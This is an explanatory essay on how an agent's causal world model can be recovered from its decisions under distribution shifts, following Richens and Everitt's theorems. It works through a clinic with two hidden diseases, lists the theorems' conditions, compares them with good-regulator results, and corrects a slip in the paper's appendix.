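# Recovering an agent's causal world model from how it behaves under distribution shift

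## Causal models, decisions and distribution shifts

A causal world model is an account of what causes what in an environment, detailed enough to predict the effects of outside changes. To find out whether an agent has such a model and what it contains, an investigator can try to look inside the agent, or can change its surroundings, tell it what has changed, and watch what it chooses. For example, if a doctor stops prescribing a drug when she hears that everyone in the ward has had a certain vaccine, her choice reveals something about what she thinks the vaccine does. How much can an observer learn about an agent's causal model from such choices?

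Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that, under stated conditions, any agent that keeps performing well across a large enough family of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their focus was artificial agents, but the result does not depend on how an agent was built or trained, and it applies equally to a doctor or a firm. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines rewiring a thermostat so that it drives an air conditioner instead of a heater. Each time the temperature drops, the thermostat increases its output, and the room gets colder still. It reaches its target only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. An agent that kept succeeding after every such rewiring would have to keep track of what each mechanism does.

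### That a model exists, and what is in it

Showing that an agent has a causal model takes less information than finding out what the model contains. Suppose an examiner learns only that a doctor's decisions were close to the best possible in every one of a large family of altered wards. By the theorem, the examiner may conclude that the doctor's way of deciding determines an approximate causal model of the diseases. But an examiner who knows no medicine still doesn't know which disease causes which. To find out, the examiner needs to know what the doctor decided in each ward and what the doctor is trying to achieve. Richens and Everitt prove that the model exists by giving a procedure for recovering its contents.

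Decision theorists have studied how to recover an agent's causal beliefs from its choices without requiring the agent to perform well. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) considers a decision maker who ranks interventions, such as a central bank comparing interest rates. Suppose the bank is indifferent between setting the rate at 5% and setting the rate at 5% while also fixing unemployment at 6%. If the bank cares about unemployment, it presumably expects a 5% rate to produce 6% unemployment anyway. The paper derives conditions under which such a ranking fits some causal model, and separate conditions under which it fits only one. *Causality* (Schenone, 2018) gives axioms that preferences satisfy exactly when a unique causal graph represents them.

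Both approaches require the decision maker to rank interventions on many variables, which is demanding. In Ellis and Thysen's *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021), the decision maker only has to pick an action after seeing a dataset. This is closer to ordinary economic life, where an employee may control only effort and care only about pay, but it makes the causal model harder to identify, as Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) point out in their survey, *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*.

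The beliefs that such methods recover can be false. A bank may use a coherent but mistaken theory of unemployment to rank its options with perfect consistency. Richens and Everitt limit such errors by requiring good performance, because an agent that does well under enough changes cannot be badly wrong about the causes that matter to its task.

Neither inference shows that the agent contains anything resembling a diagram of causes. An *implicit causal world model* is a causal model of the environment that an agent's behaviour determines, whether or not any part of the agent represents it explicitly. Levine stresses this limit of the theorem and discusses a close parallel, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, even if they have no such function in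 mind.

### A clinic with two hidden diseases

An example makes the definitions easier to follow. A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have disease X, disease Y, both or neither. No test reveals either disease. The variable X is 1 if the patient has disease X and 0 if not, and Y is defined the same way. X causes Y. As illustrative numbers, 40% of patients have X, 80% of patients with X develop Y, and 30% of patients without X develop Y from another cause. Richens and Everitt introduce their proof with a worked example of the same form, a two-way decision with two hidden binary variables.

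These facts make up a *causal Bayesian network*. Its first ingredient is a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of variables joined by arrows such that no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Here the graph is just X → Y. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents, or direct causes. The network also contains, for every variable, a probability for each of its values given the values of its parents: P(X=1) = 0.4, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.3. Multiplying these together gives the joint distribution, the probability of every combination of values:

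- neither disease: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- Y alone: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- X alone: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08
- both diseases: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

With more variables, the probability of a full set of values is still the product, over all the variables, of P(value | values of its parents).

A Bayesian network reproduces the joint distribution of its variables, but it is causal only if it also correctly predicts the effects of interventions. An *intervention* is an outside change to how a variable gets its value, and the simplest kind forces the variable to a fixed value. The notation do(X = 0) means forcing X to be 0, for instance by giving every patient a drug that prevents the disease. Removing the factor for X and setting X to 0 in the other factors, which are otherwise unchanged, gives the resulting distribution. In the clinic, P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.3, because preventing X does not change the mechanism that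 produces Y.

Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Of the patients who have Y, 64% (0.32/0.50) also have X, so a doctor who learned that a patient had Y would raise her estimate of the chance of X from 40% to 64%. Deliberately giving a patient Y would leave the chance of X at 40%, since Y does not cause X. In Levine's everyday example, seeing smoke is evidence of fire, but running a smoke machine does not start one.

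Confusing the two can lead to bad decisions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else. Suppose, in a version of this model, that A cures only patients in the youngest 40% of the clinic's population and B cures only those in the youngest 20%. In the clinic's records, nobody on A recovers, while a quarter of those on B do. But giving everyone A would cure 40% of patients, compared with 20% for B. An agent that learned only from the records would choose B, the worse treatment.

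### Two graphs with the same statistics

Someone who watched the doctor's patients for years, and could somehow see both diseases, would learn the four joint probabilities as accurately as they liked, but would still not know which way the arrow points. Suppose that Y causes X instead, with P(Y=1) = 0.5, P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.64 and P(X=1 | Y=0) = 0.16. Multiplying these out gives the same joint probabilities, 0.42, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.32.

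The two networks give different results when someone intervenes. Preventing X lowers the rate of Y from 50% to 30% if X causes Y, but leaves it at 50% if Y causes X.

Statisticians call graphs that imply the same pattern of statistical associations *Markov equivalent*. Ambuehl and colleagues give the standard test, due to Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring arrowheads, and the same *v-colliders*, places where two variables with no link between them both point into a third. X → Y and Y → X are equivalent because they have the same link and no v-colliders. Among three variables, the chain A → B → C is equivalent to the fork A ← B → C, but neither is equivalent to A → B ← C. Passive data therefore provide some information about causes, but often too little to determine the graph. A quantity is *identifiable* if the available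 data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. The direction of the arrow between X and Y is not identifiable from the joint distribution alone.

Richens and Everitt conclude that, in machine learning, predicting labels from features can require causal discovery. With enough examples, a program can learn the exact joint distribution of features and labels without determining whether the labels cause the features or the reverse. To predict well after an intervention on either, it must get the causal direction from its training data or its built-in assumptions.

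### Shifts that do not presuppose the graph

Here, a *distribution shift* is a change that an intervention makes to the environment's probabilities. For example, a new ward where every patient has had the preventive drug is a shifted version of the old one. Richens and Everitt mention changes that don't fit this definition, including the arrival of new variables and selection, as when a clinic starts to admit only patients with symptoms. They keep the agent's objective fixed.

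An observer who wants to discover the causal graph cannot choose interventions that assume it. For example, making Y copy X creates a loop in the graph if Y in fact causes X, because each variable then causes the other. Richens and Everitt therefore use *local interventions*, which apply a function f to a variable's value, where f may not refer to any other variable. The variable first gets a value by its usual mechanism, f replaces that value, and everything downstream responds to the replacement. Given the variable's parents, the new probability of a value v is the sum of the old probabilities of all the values that f maps to v. Forcing a variable to a constant and sliding an object in an image a few pixels to the left are both local interventions.

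For a two-valued disease there are four such functions: always 0, always 1, leave unchanged, and flip. Flipping X in the clinic gives the disease to those who would not have had it and removes it from those who would, so P(X=1) becomes 0.6. If X causes Y, the rate of Y then rises to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

A *mixture of interventions* applies one of several interventions, each with a stated probability. For example, adding random noise to a measurement shifts the reading by a randomly chosen amount. In the clinic, a mixture could be a ward where three quarters of the patients have had the drug that prevents X and the other quarter have been deliberately infected with both diseases. The doctor knows these proportions but not which intervention each patient received. The joint distribution in the ward is the average of the distributions that the separate interventions produce, weighted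 by the proportions.

### The doctor's decision

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal Bayesian network with a node for the agent's decision and a node for its *utility*, the numerical score whose average the agent tries to maximize. In the clinic, the decision D is 1 for treating and 0 for withholding treatment. Arrows run from D, X and Y into the utility node because the score depends on all three. Arrows into the decision node show what the agent can observe before choosing, and here there are none. There is also no arrow from D to X or Y, because treatment changes how well the patient fares but not whether the patient had either disease. The task is therefore *unmediated*, meaning that the decision does not affect the environment variables on which utility depends. In a *mediated* task, such as steering a car, the decision does affect those variables.

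Withholding treatment has utility 0.4 whatever the patient has. Treating a healthy patient has utility 0, treating one with both diseases has utility 1, and the other cases fall in between.

| X, Y | Probability | Utility of treating | Utility of withholding | Gain from treating | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.168 |
| 0, 1 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
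| 1, 0 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| 1, 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.192 |

The last column adds up to 0.058. Treating has an expected utility of 0.458, compared with 0.4 for withholding, so the doctor treats in the unshifted clinic.

A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing a decision based on what it observes. This doctor observes nothing, so her policy is a single probability of treating, and the best one is 1. If a test revealed Y, her policy would be a probability of treating for each test result. *Regret* is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's policy. A doctor who never treats has a regret of 0.058, and one who tosses a coin has half that, 0.029. A *regret bound* is an upper limit on regret.

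Richens and Everitt describe an agent's behaviour across many shifts with a *policy oracle*, a function that takes a shift as input and returns the policy the agent would follow under it. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a known treatment, and who must make good decisions immediately, without experimenting. The oracle is given the shift, whereas real agents often have to work out for themselves what has changed. Richens and Everitt argue that this difference strengthens their conclusion, because an agent that copes without being told about a shift could cope equally well if told, by ignoring the information. Any knowledge an agent must have to handle shifts it is told about is therefore also necessary when it isn't told.

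Now put two doctors in the clinic. Both know the joint distribution and the utilities. One correctly believes that X causes Y, and her colleague believes that Y causes X, with the probabilities given earlier for the reversed arrow. In the unshifted clinic they compute the same gain, 0.058, and both treat. Forcing a single disease to a fixed value changes their calculations but does not separate their choices:

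| Shift | Expected gain from treating if X causes Y | Expected gain if Y causes X | Decision of both doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 0) | −0.25 | −0.15 | withhold |
| do(X = 1) | 0.52 | 0.40 | treat |
| do(Y = 0) | −0.16 | −0.304 | withhold |
| do(Y = 1) | 0.30 | 0.42 | treat |

The mistaken doctor has zero regret under all four shifts, so an observer who tried only these could not tell her from her colleague. The observer can infer from each decision whether the expected gain is positive or negative, but not how large it is.

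The two doctors decide differently in the mixed ward, where three quarters of the patients have had the drug that prevents X and a quarter have both diseases. Treating a patient with both diseases gains 0.6. The doctor with the correct model computes 0.75 × (−0.25) + 0.25 × 0.6 = −0.0375 and withholds treatment. Her colleague computes 0.75 × (−0.15) + 0.25 × 0.6 = +0.0375 and treats, with a regret of 0.0375. An observer who knows the utilities, and knows that each doctor is following one of these two models, can infer the direction of the arrow from that one decision. An observer who doesn't know the candidate models has to vary the proportions in the ward until the decision changes, which is how Richens and Everitt's procedure recovers the probabilities themselves.

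## What the theorem guarantees and which conditions to check

Richens and Everitt prove three theorems. Theorems 1 and 2 go from an agent's decisions to a causal model, and Theorem 3 goes from a causal model to good decisions.

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that follows an optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions. In almost all environments that meet the conditions listed below, these policies together determine the causal graph over the ancestors of the utility and the joint distribution of those ancestors. A variable's *ancestors* are all the variables with a directed path to it.

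Theorem 2 applies even if the agent makes mistakes. If its regret is at most δ under every shift, its policies determine an approximate causal model. Each probability in that model differs from the true one by at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The recovered graph has no false arrows, but it may lack some that represent weak effects.

Anyone who has the true causal model can work out the best policy under any shift, including non-local ones, for any utility that depends on the model's variables (Theorem 3). Suppose the clinic introduces a drug that prevents disease Y only in patients who have disease X. This intervention is not local, because its effect on Y depends on X, but the best policy is still easy to calculate from the graph and probabilities. The 32% of patients who would have had both diseases now have X alone, which brings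 that group to 40%. The expected gain from treating is 0.42 × (−0.4) + 0.18 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.2 = −0.07, so the doctor should stop treating.

Theorem 3 also covers approximate models. If every probability in the model is within ε of the truth, regret grows in proportion to ε while ε is small. A wrong probability changes the doctor's decision only when it changes the sign of the computed gain. The true gain must then be smaller than the error in the computed gain, so she loses little by choosing wrongly. By Theorems 2 and 3, an approximate causal model is both necessary and sufficient for low regret under local interventions.

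### Which variables the recovered model contains

Theorem 1 covers only ancestors of the utility, so it leaves some variables out. Suppose that X also causes a fever, which the doctor measures before deciding, and that Y causes a faint rash, which nobody notices. Neither symptom directly affects how well the patient fares. The fever is still an ancestor of the utility because it influences the doctor's decision, which influences the utility. The recovered model therefore includes the probability of fever with and without X. The rash influences nothing, so a doctor could be wrong about it and still have zero regret.

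The model includes the diseases, even though the doctor never sees them. Richens and Everitt find this surprising because the observer watches only one variable, the decision. Methods for discovering causes usually measure how an intervention affects many variables.

A recovered model can be used for purposes the agent never had. The hospital could use the probabilities recovered from the doctor's treatment decisions to decide whom to isolate, if isolation were worthwhile only for patients with Y. It could not use them for a purpose that depended on the rash.

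### Six conditions

Richens and Everitt assume that every variable has finitely many possible values. Anyone applying the theorems to a particular agent should also check six other conditions.

1. The observer has a complete list of the variables. A list is *causally sufficient* if it includes every common cause of the variables on it. The agent does not have to observe these variables, but the observer must be able to name them and describe interventions on them. To find the causes of Y, the observer works out how the probability of Y changes as each other variable takes different values, with the rest held fixed. Multiplying the probabilities found in this way gives the joint distribution, but only if nothing outside the list ties the variables together. Suppose that neither disease causes the other, and that an unlisted gene makes both more likely in a way that reproduces the clinic's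 four joint probabilities. Preventing X then leaves Y at 50%, and preventing Y leaves X at 40%. The observer would conclude that the diseases are unrelated and that 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of patients have neither, when the true figure is 42%.

2. The observer knows the agent's utility function. A change of decision marks a point where two options have equal expected utility. That gives an equation, and the observer can solve it for a probability only if the utilities in it are known. Otherwise, a doctor who withholds treatment because she thinks Y is rare looks just like one who thinks that treating Y does little good.

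3. The task is unmediated. Richens and Everitt compare the agent's options against a single distribution of the environment, which makes sense only if the decision leaves that distribution alone. If the treatment could itself cause Y, treated and untreated patients would have different rates of disease, and the doctor's choice would depend on both sets of rates at once. Richens and Everitt use the condition to simplify the proof and expect that the result holds without it.

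4. The best decision depends on the environment. Richens and Everitt call this *domain dependence*. If treatment helped everyone, including healthy patients, the doctor would treat in every ward and an observer would learn nothing about the diseases. The clinic meets the condition because treatment harms healthy patients and helps the rest. It would fail the condition if the doctor had perfect tests for both diseases. She could then treat everyone with at least one disease and nobody else, and this rule would be best however common the diseases were. She would need to know what the treatment does, but not what causes what.

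5. The agent does well under every mixture of local interventions, and also when some of its information is hidden. Two diseases with four functions each give sixteen combinations before any mixing, and ten diseases give more than a million. The observer needs mixtures to learn the size of a gain as well as its sign. Hiding information, which Richens and Everitt call *masking*, stops the agent from relying on what it can see. Suppose a test reveals Y. Treatment is best for every patient who tests positive, with or without X, so the doctor's choices about those patients reveal nothing about X. If the observer hides the result, she has to take into account how common both diseases are. To learn about the fever, the observer leaves it visible and hides everything else.

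6. The agent knows which shift has occurred. The doctor in the clinic has no tests, so if nobody told her about the shift she would have to follow the same policy in every ward. If she always treated, her regret would be 0.25 in a ward where every patient had received the drug that prevents X. An agent that copes without being told also qualifies. A doctor who hears an announcement but doesn't believe it is a different matter, since her choices then reflect a ward other than the one the observer has in mind.

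Good performance under every mixture is the hardest condition to meet. There are infinitely many mixtures, so an examiner can only test a sample and assume the agent would do as well on the rest. The proof does not use every mixture, though. For two binary variables, Richens and Everitt need only interventions that force variables to fixed values, and mixtures of these. They expect that an observer could recover part of the causal model from an agent that copes with fewer shifts, but they do not prove how much.

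### What "almost all" leaves out

Theorems 1 and 2 hold for almost all environments, where an environment is defined by the probabilities in its causal network and the entries in its utility table. Richens and Everitt show that the method can fail only when these numbers exactly satisfy certain polynomial equations. The solutions have zero volume in the space of all possible numbers, just as a line has zero area, so an environment drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

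One example of an exception has three variables in a chain, X → Y → U. X sets the variance of Y, whose mean is always zero, and the utility is U = D + Y, where D is the agent's decision. Changing X changes the variance of U but not its expected value. Because the agent maximizes expected utility, it has no reason to respond to X, and the arrow from X to Y can't be inferred from its decisions.

The example also violates domain dependence. Y is added to D, so the largest available D is best whatever happens to Y, and the best decision doesn't depend on the environment. Changing the clinic example separates the two problems. Suppose Y lowers a patient's score by 0.2 whether or not the doctor treats, and treatment helps patients with X and harms the others. The best decision now depends on how common X is, so domain dependence holds. But Y still changes the scores for treating and not treating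 by the same amount, so an observer could learn from the doctor's decisions how common X is, and not how often X leads to Y.

This case is an exception only because two entries in a table of gains are exactly equal. That would never happen if the entries were random, but people who write utility functions don't choose them at random. They often add up separate terms for the things they care about, and some of those terms will be the same for every available decision. "Almost all" is therefore less reassuring when the objective is written by hand. Before relying on the theorem, an observer should check that each variable that directly affects the utility changes the *difference* in utility between the agent's options, not just the utility itself.

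Near-exceptions also matter when the agent is imperfect. If Y changed the gain from treating by only a thousandth, a perfect doctor's choices would still reveal how often X leads to Y, but a doctor with a regret of a hundredth could ignore Y altogether.

### Earlier theorems about models and control

The idea that good control requires a model is much older than this result. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to a system's state, where the state and the response together produce an outcome. They defined successful regulation as giving the outcome the lowest possible *entropy*, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. For example, if a room's temperature is the outdoor temperature plus whatever a heater adds, a perfect regulator adds exactly enough heat to keep the room's temperature constant. By this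 measure, a room always at 5°C is as well regulated as one always at 20°C.

Conant and Ashby's proof first shows that, in any given state, all the responses an optimal regulator uses lead to the same outcome. If they led to different outcomes, moving probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy. The regulator therefore needs only one response in each state. Conant and Ashby call the simplest optimal regulator a model of the system because it has a single response for each of the system's states. They acknowledge that other regulators can be just as successful without being models in this sense, but describe them as unnecessarily complex.

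John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that this is hardly what people mean by a model. If the outcome depended only on the difference between the response and the state, a regulator that copied the state would be perfect, and the copy would count as a model no matter how complicated the system was. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state directly, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that Conant and Ashby prove less than they claim in their title.

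These critics repair the theorem in different ways. Virgo and colleagues define a good regulator as one that can keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as it receives new inputs. Their theorem needs very few assumptions, but the beliefs may be trivial. They account for simple robots that perform tasks with no apparent model by attributing such trivial beliefs to them, and they stress that the beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the machine.

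Wentworth adds assumptions to get a nontrivial model. His regulator receives data in two rounds and can keep only a summary of the first round until it acts. The second round determines which of many possible problems it faces, so the summary has to keep everything that could be relevant to any of them. Suppose that storing information carries a penalty, and that any difference in the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the first round of data, matters to at least one of those problems. Then the best summary carries exactly the same information as those probabilities.

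Richens and Everitt use a large family of shifts in a similar way. A constant response may be enough for an agent that faces one environment, but an agent that must cope with every mixture has to respond differently to environments that differ in small ways, and the pattern of its responses contains the causal probabilities. They describe their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. That is a fair description of the result's content, since a copy of the current state is not enough to satisfy their conditions. But their theorem, unlike Wentworth's, does not require the agent to store anything in particular.

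The causal hierarchy theorem, due to Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, is one of two results from causal inference that come closer to Theorem 1. It shows that in almost every environment, observing the joint distribution of the variables isn't enough to determine the effects of some interventions, such as preventing X in the clinic. This doesn't imply that a robust agent needs a causal model, and Richens and Everitt give two reasons. The agent may have learned by experimenting as well as by observing. Making good decisions also looks easier than predicting the effect of every intervention, because the doctor needs to know only which of two options is better. Theorem 1 shows that it isn't easier when the family of shifts is large enough, because the best decisions under all mixtures are enough to answer every question about interventions on the utility's ancestors.

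*Transportability* theory specifies which facts about the causal graph an analyst needs to apply findings from one population to another, for instance from a drug trial in one city to a city with older residents. It assumes that all the analyst's assumptions can be written as constraints on that graph. Machine-learning systems also rely on other assumptions, such as a built-in preference for some kinds of pattern over others, and Richens and Everitt accept that these may be good enough for many practical tasks. A proof that agents need causal models would be circular if it assumed that agents use only causal assumptions. Theorems 1 and 2 avoid this circularity because they don't restrict how the agent arrived at its policies.

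### Has the agent learned a model?

Richens and Everitt write in their abstract that a robust agent "must have learned an approximate causal model". Their formal result is that the agent's policy, as a function of the shift and of what the agent observes, is *informationally equivalent* to such a model. This means that one can work out the model from the policy, and a policy with low regret from the model.

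A lookup table can meet this standard. In the clinic, the expected gain from treating in a mixed ward is the weighted average of the gains in the unmixed wards. A program could store sixteen numbers, one for each combination of local interventions on X and Y, average them using the announced proportions, and treat whenever the result is positive. If the numbers are right, the program has zero regret under every mixture. No part of it represents a disease or an arrow, but the causal information can still be recovered from its numbers. For example, the number it stores for do(X = 0) is −0.25. The gain from treating is −0.4 for a healthy patient and 0.1 for one with Y alone, so anyone who knows the utilities can work out that 30% of patients without X develop Y.

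The table contains the causal information, so it has an implicit causal model. But it has no part that a person could point to as the model, or that the program could use for a different purpose without first doing the observer's calculation.

The table's size gives some reason to think that capable agents are not like this. For ten diseases, the table would need more than a million numbers. A causal network in which each disease had at most two direct causes would need at most forty probabilities, along with the utilities. An agent with limited memory and experience would do better with something closer to the network. But this argument depends on limits that the theorems of Richens and Everitt don't include. Wentworth has to assume that using more storage is a disadvantage to get his conclusion about what a regulator keeps, and a similar claim about causal models would presumably need a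 similar assumption.

"Learned" also implies that the information is in the agent, but it may not be if the agent retrains after each shift. For example, a program might enter a new ward, treat 500 patients, withhold treatment from another 500, and from then on do whatever worked better on average. It erases its records before moving to the next ward. Once it has settled on a policy, its regret is close to zero in almost every case. An observer who compared its settled policies across wards could recover the arrow from X to Y and its associated probabilities. That causal information is in the wards rather than the program, which never stores more than two averages and has no information about the next ward until it has experimented there.

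Richens and Everitt allow for this case, since their policy oracle leaves open what data the agent used to find its policies. For an agent that retrains, their theorems show that the original training data and the data from all the shifted environments together determine the causal model. Because this result is about the data, it does not show that the agent itself contains a causal model, though it is useful for proving that some kinds of transfer are impossible.

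The stronger claim concerns the *zero-shot* setting, in which an agent adapts without retraining. The paper's example is a doctor who has just changed wards. She has no results from the new ward to learn from, so she must choose well there using only what she already knew and what was in the announcement.

This answers the retraining objection, provided the announcement does not reveal the intervention's effects. A doctor told that "everyone here has had the drug that prevents X" still has to work out what happens to Y. If she were also told that Y had fallen to 30%, she could choose well without knowing why. Local interventions help because an examiner can describe one without mentioning its effects on other variables. An examiner should also check that the agent gets no feedback during the test, because a program that keeps notes on recent patients and consults them before each decision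 can learn from a new ward even if nobody retrains it.

The lookup table adapts instantly and without new data, so the zero-shot setting does not rule it out. The setting also doesn't show where the information came from. An engineer could have computed the sixteen numbers from a medical textbook and typed them in, and the program would satisfy the theorems without having learned anything. To say that an agent learned, an examiner would need to know which shifts it encountered in training. If the agent did well in a thousand wards after training in only three others, it worked out what to do from those three and from whatever its designers built in, but if it trained in all thousand, it may only remember what worked in each.

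## Reading the causal model off an optimal agent's choices

In the mixed ward described earlier, three quarters of the patients had taken the drug that prevents X and the other quarter had both diseases. The doctor with the correct causal model withheld treatment. If only 60% of the patients had taken the drug, her expected gain from treating would have been 0.6 × (−0.25) + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.09, and she would have treated. Her *indifference point* is the proportion, somewhere between 60% and 75%, at which treating and withholding have the same expected utility. Richens and Everitt recover the whole causal model by measuring such points.

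An observer knows how much treatment helps a patient with both diseases, because the utility table lists that number. The observer doesn't know how much harm treatment does, on average, in a ward where nobody has X, because that depends on how many of the patients have Y. The greater this average harm, the fewer patients from that ward it takes to cancel out the benefit to patients with both diseases. The observer can therefore work out the harm from the agent's indifference point and the known benefit.

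### From an indifference point to a probability

Suppose the doctor is optimal, meaning that she has zero regret in every ward. To recover one probability, the observer does the following:

1. Choose a *target intervention* that leaves one variable free to vary, such as do(X = 0), and note the agent's decision under it.
2. Choose a *reference intervention* that forces every variable to a fixed value and makes a different decision best.
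3. Mix the two, with probability q on the target and 1 − q on the reference, and vary q until the agent's decision changes.
4. Convert that value of q into the difference in expected utility between the two decisions under the target.
5. Solve for the unknown probability.

The observer can choose the reference without consulting the agent, because once every variable has a fixed value, the utility table shows which decision is best and by how much. Domain dependence guarantees that a suitable reference exists. If the agent's decision under the target were best for every combination of values, it would be best in every ward, and the task would not be domain dependent. Nobody has to infect any patients, provided the doctor can adapt from an announcement alone, because the observer needs only the decision the doctor would make in such a ward.

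For the fourth step, let A be the expected gain from treating under the target intervention, and B the gain under the reference. A mixture averages the two distributions, so the gain in the mixed ward is the average of the two gains:

qA + (1 − q)B

As q rises from 0 to 1, this moves in a straight line from B to A. One of these is positive and the other negative, because different decisions are best at the two ends, so the line crosses zero exactly once. At the crossing, qA + (1 − q)B = 0. Collecting the terms in q gives q(B − A) = B, and therefore

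q = B/(B − A) = 1/(1 − A/B).

The observer has measured q and knows B, so the useful form is the one solved for A:

A = B(1 − 1/q)

The last step uses the fact that only one variable was free under the target. In the ward without X, every patient has either neither disease or Y alone. Let p be the unknown proportion with Y, and let b₀ and b₁ be the gains from treating a patient without Y and one with it. Then A = (1 − p)b₀ + pb₁, which gives

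p = (A − b₀)/(b₁ − b₀).

### The clinic worked through

The observer begins with do(X = 0). The doctor withholds treatment, so the reference must make treating best. Giving every patient both diseases does this, with a gain of 0.6. The observer now varies the proportions and finds that the doctor treats when q is below 0.706 and withholds when it is above. The gain in the ward without X is therefore

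A = 0.6 × (1 − 1/0.706) = −0.25.

Treating a healthy patient gains −0.4 and treating one with Y alone gains 0.1, so

p = (−0.25 + 0.4)/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.15/0.5 = 0.3.

When nobody has X, 30% of patients have Y.

Under do(X = 1) the doctor treats, so the reference must make withholding best. Only a ward of healthy patients does that, because treating them has a gain of −0.4. The doctor's decision changes at q = 0.435, which gives A = −0.4 × (1 − 1/0.435) = 0.52. The gain is 0.2 for a patient with X alone and 0.6 for one with both diseases, so the proportion of patients who have Y when everybody has X is p = (0.52 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.8.

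The observer then fixes Y and leaves X free, and repeats the same steps:

| Target | Decision under target | Reference | B | Indifference point q | A | Recovered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 0) | withhold | do(X = 1, Y = 1) | 0.6 | 0.706 | −0.25 | P(Y=1) = 0.3 |
| do(X = 1) | treat | do(X = 0, Y = 0) | −0.4 | 0.435 | 0.52 | P(Y=1) = 0.8 |
| do(Y = 0) | withhold | do(X = 1, Y = 1) | 0.6 | 0.789 | −0.16 | P(X=1) = 0.4 |
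| do(Y = 1) | treat | do(X = 0, Y = 0) | −0.4 | 0.571 | 0.30 | P(X=1) = 0.4 |

Forcing X from 0 to 1 raises the rate of Y from 30% to 80%, so X causes Y. Forcing Y from 0 to 1 leaves the rate of X at 40%, so Y does not cause X. Multiplying the probability of each value of X by the probability of Y at that value gives the joint distribution. The observer now has the complete causal network without having seen any diagnoses, test results or outcomes.

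The doctor and the colleague who had the arrow reversed chose differently in the mixed ward because the ward's 75% fell between the doctor's indifference point and the colleague's, which is 0.8.

The choice of reference does not affect the answer. Under do(X = 0), the observer could have used a ward where every patient has Y alone, with a gain of 0.1. The doctor would then have switched at q = 0.286, and 0.1 × (1 − 1/0.286) is again −0.25. With a ward where every patient has X alone, she would have switched at 0.444, which also gives −0.25. The observer can therefore check a measurement by repeating it with another reference. If the results disagree, either the observer has the wrong utilities or the doctor is not optimal.

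Richens and Everitt illustrate the method with a doctor who decides whether to give a painkiller to patients who may have either of two unobservable diseases. Withholding the drug scores zero. Giving it scores the relief it brings, which depends on the diseases, minus a fixed penalty. The penalty has to lie between the smallest and largest possible relief, or the same decision would be best for every patient. Their algorithm for this case makes and compares the four measurements in the table. If Y responds to X, it adds the arrow X → Y. If X responds to Y, it adds Y → X. If neither responds to the other, it adds no arrow and multiplies the two separate probabilities to get the joint distribution.

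Once the algorithm has found that Y responds to X, it doesn't compare the two values for X. An observer should compare them anyway. Two diseases in an acyclic graph cannot cause each other, so if each seemed to respond to the other, one of the method's assumptions would be false.

### Which decision holds on which side

Appendix B of Richens and Everitt's paper gives a simplified version of the proof, with a slip that needs correcting before the method is implemented. The agent chooses the decision that is best under the target intervention when q is above the indifference point, not below it as written there. At q = 1 the ward contains only the target intervention, so the agent must choose that decision. In the clinic, the doctor withholds treatment under do(X = 0), and in the mixed wards she withholds it when q is greater than 0.706.

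The order is correct in Appendix C, where Richens and Everitt give the full proof, and in *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong. The formula for q is correct in both appendices.

The slip matters because Richens and Everitt find the indifference point by counting decisions. They draw many values of q uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and ask for the agent's decision at each. The reference's best decision remains best from 0 up to the indifference point, so the fraction of draws that produce it approaches that point as the number of draws grows. In the ward without X, the doctor would treat in about 70.6% of draws.

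Appendix B instead equates the indifference point with the chance of getting the *target's* best decision. An observer who followed this would count the 29.4% of draws in which the doctor withheld treatment and calculate P(Y=1) = −2.08 in the ward without X, which is obviously wrong because a probability can't be negative. In the ward where everyone has X, the same error gives P(Y=1) = 0.27, which looks plausible, but the true value is 0.8, so the observer would wrongly conclude that X rarely leads to Y.

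The algorithm in Appendix C counts the right decisions, but the label D(q=1) is confusing because the set it names contains the decisions that are best at q = 0.

### More than two decisions

Suppose the doctor can also give a half dose. Its utility is 0.3 for a healthy patient, 0.5 for one with Y alone, and 0.8 for one with both diseases. The observer again mixes do(X = 0) with the reference in which everyone has both diseases. As q rises, the doctor gives the full treatment until q reaches 0.488, a half dose until 0.909, and nothing after that. She never switches directly from full treatment to none, because at q = 0.706, where those two have equal expected utility, the half dose is better than both.

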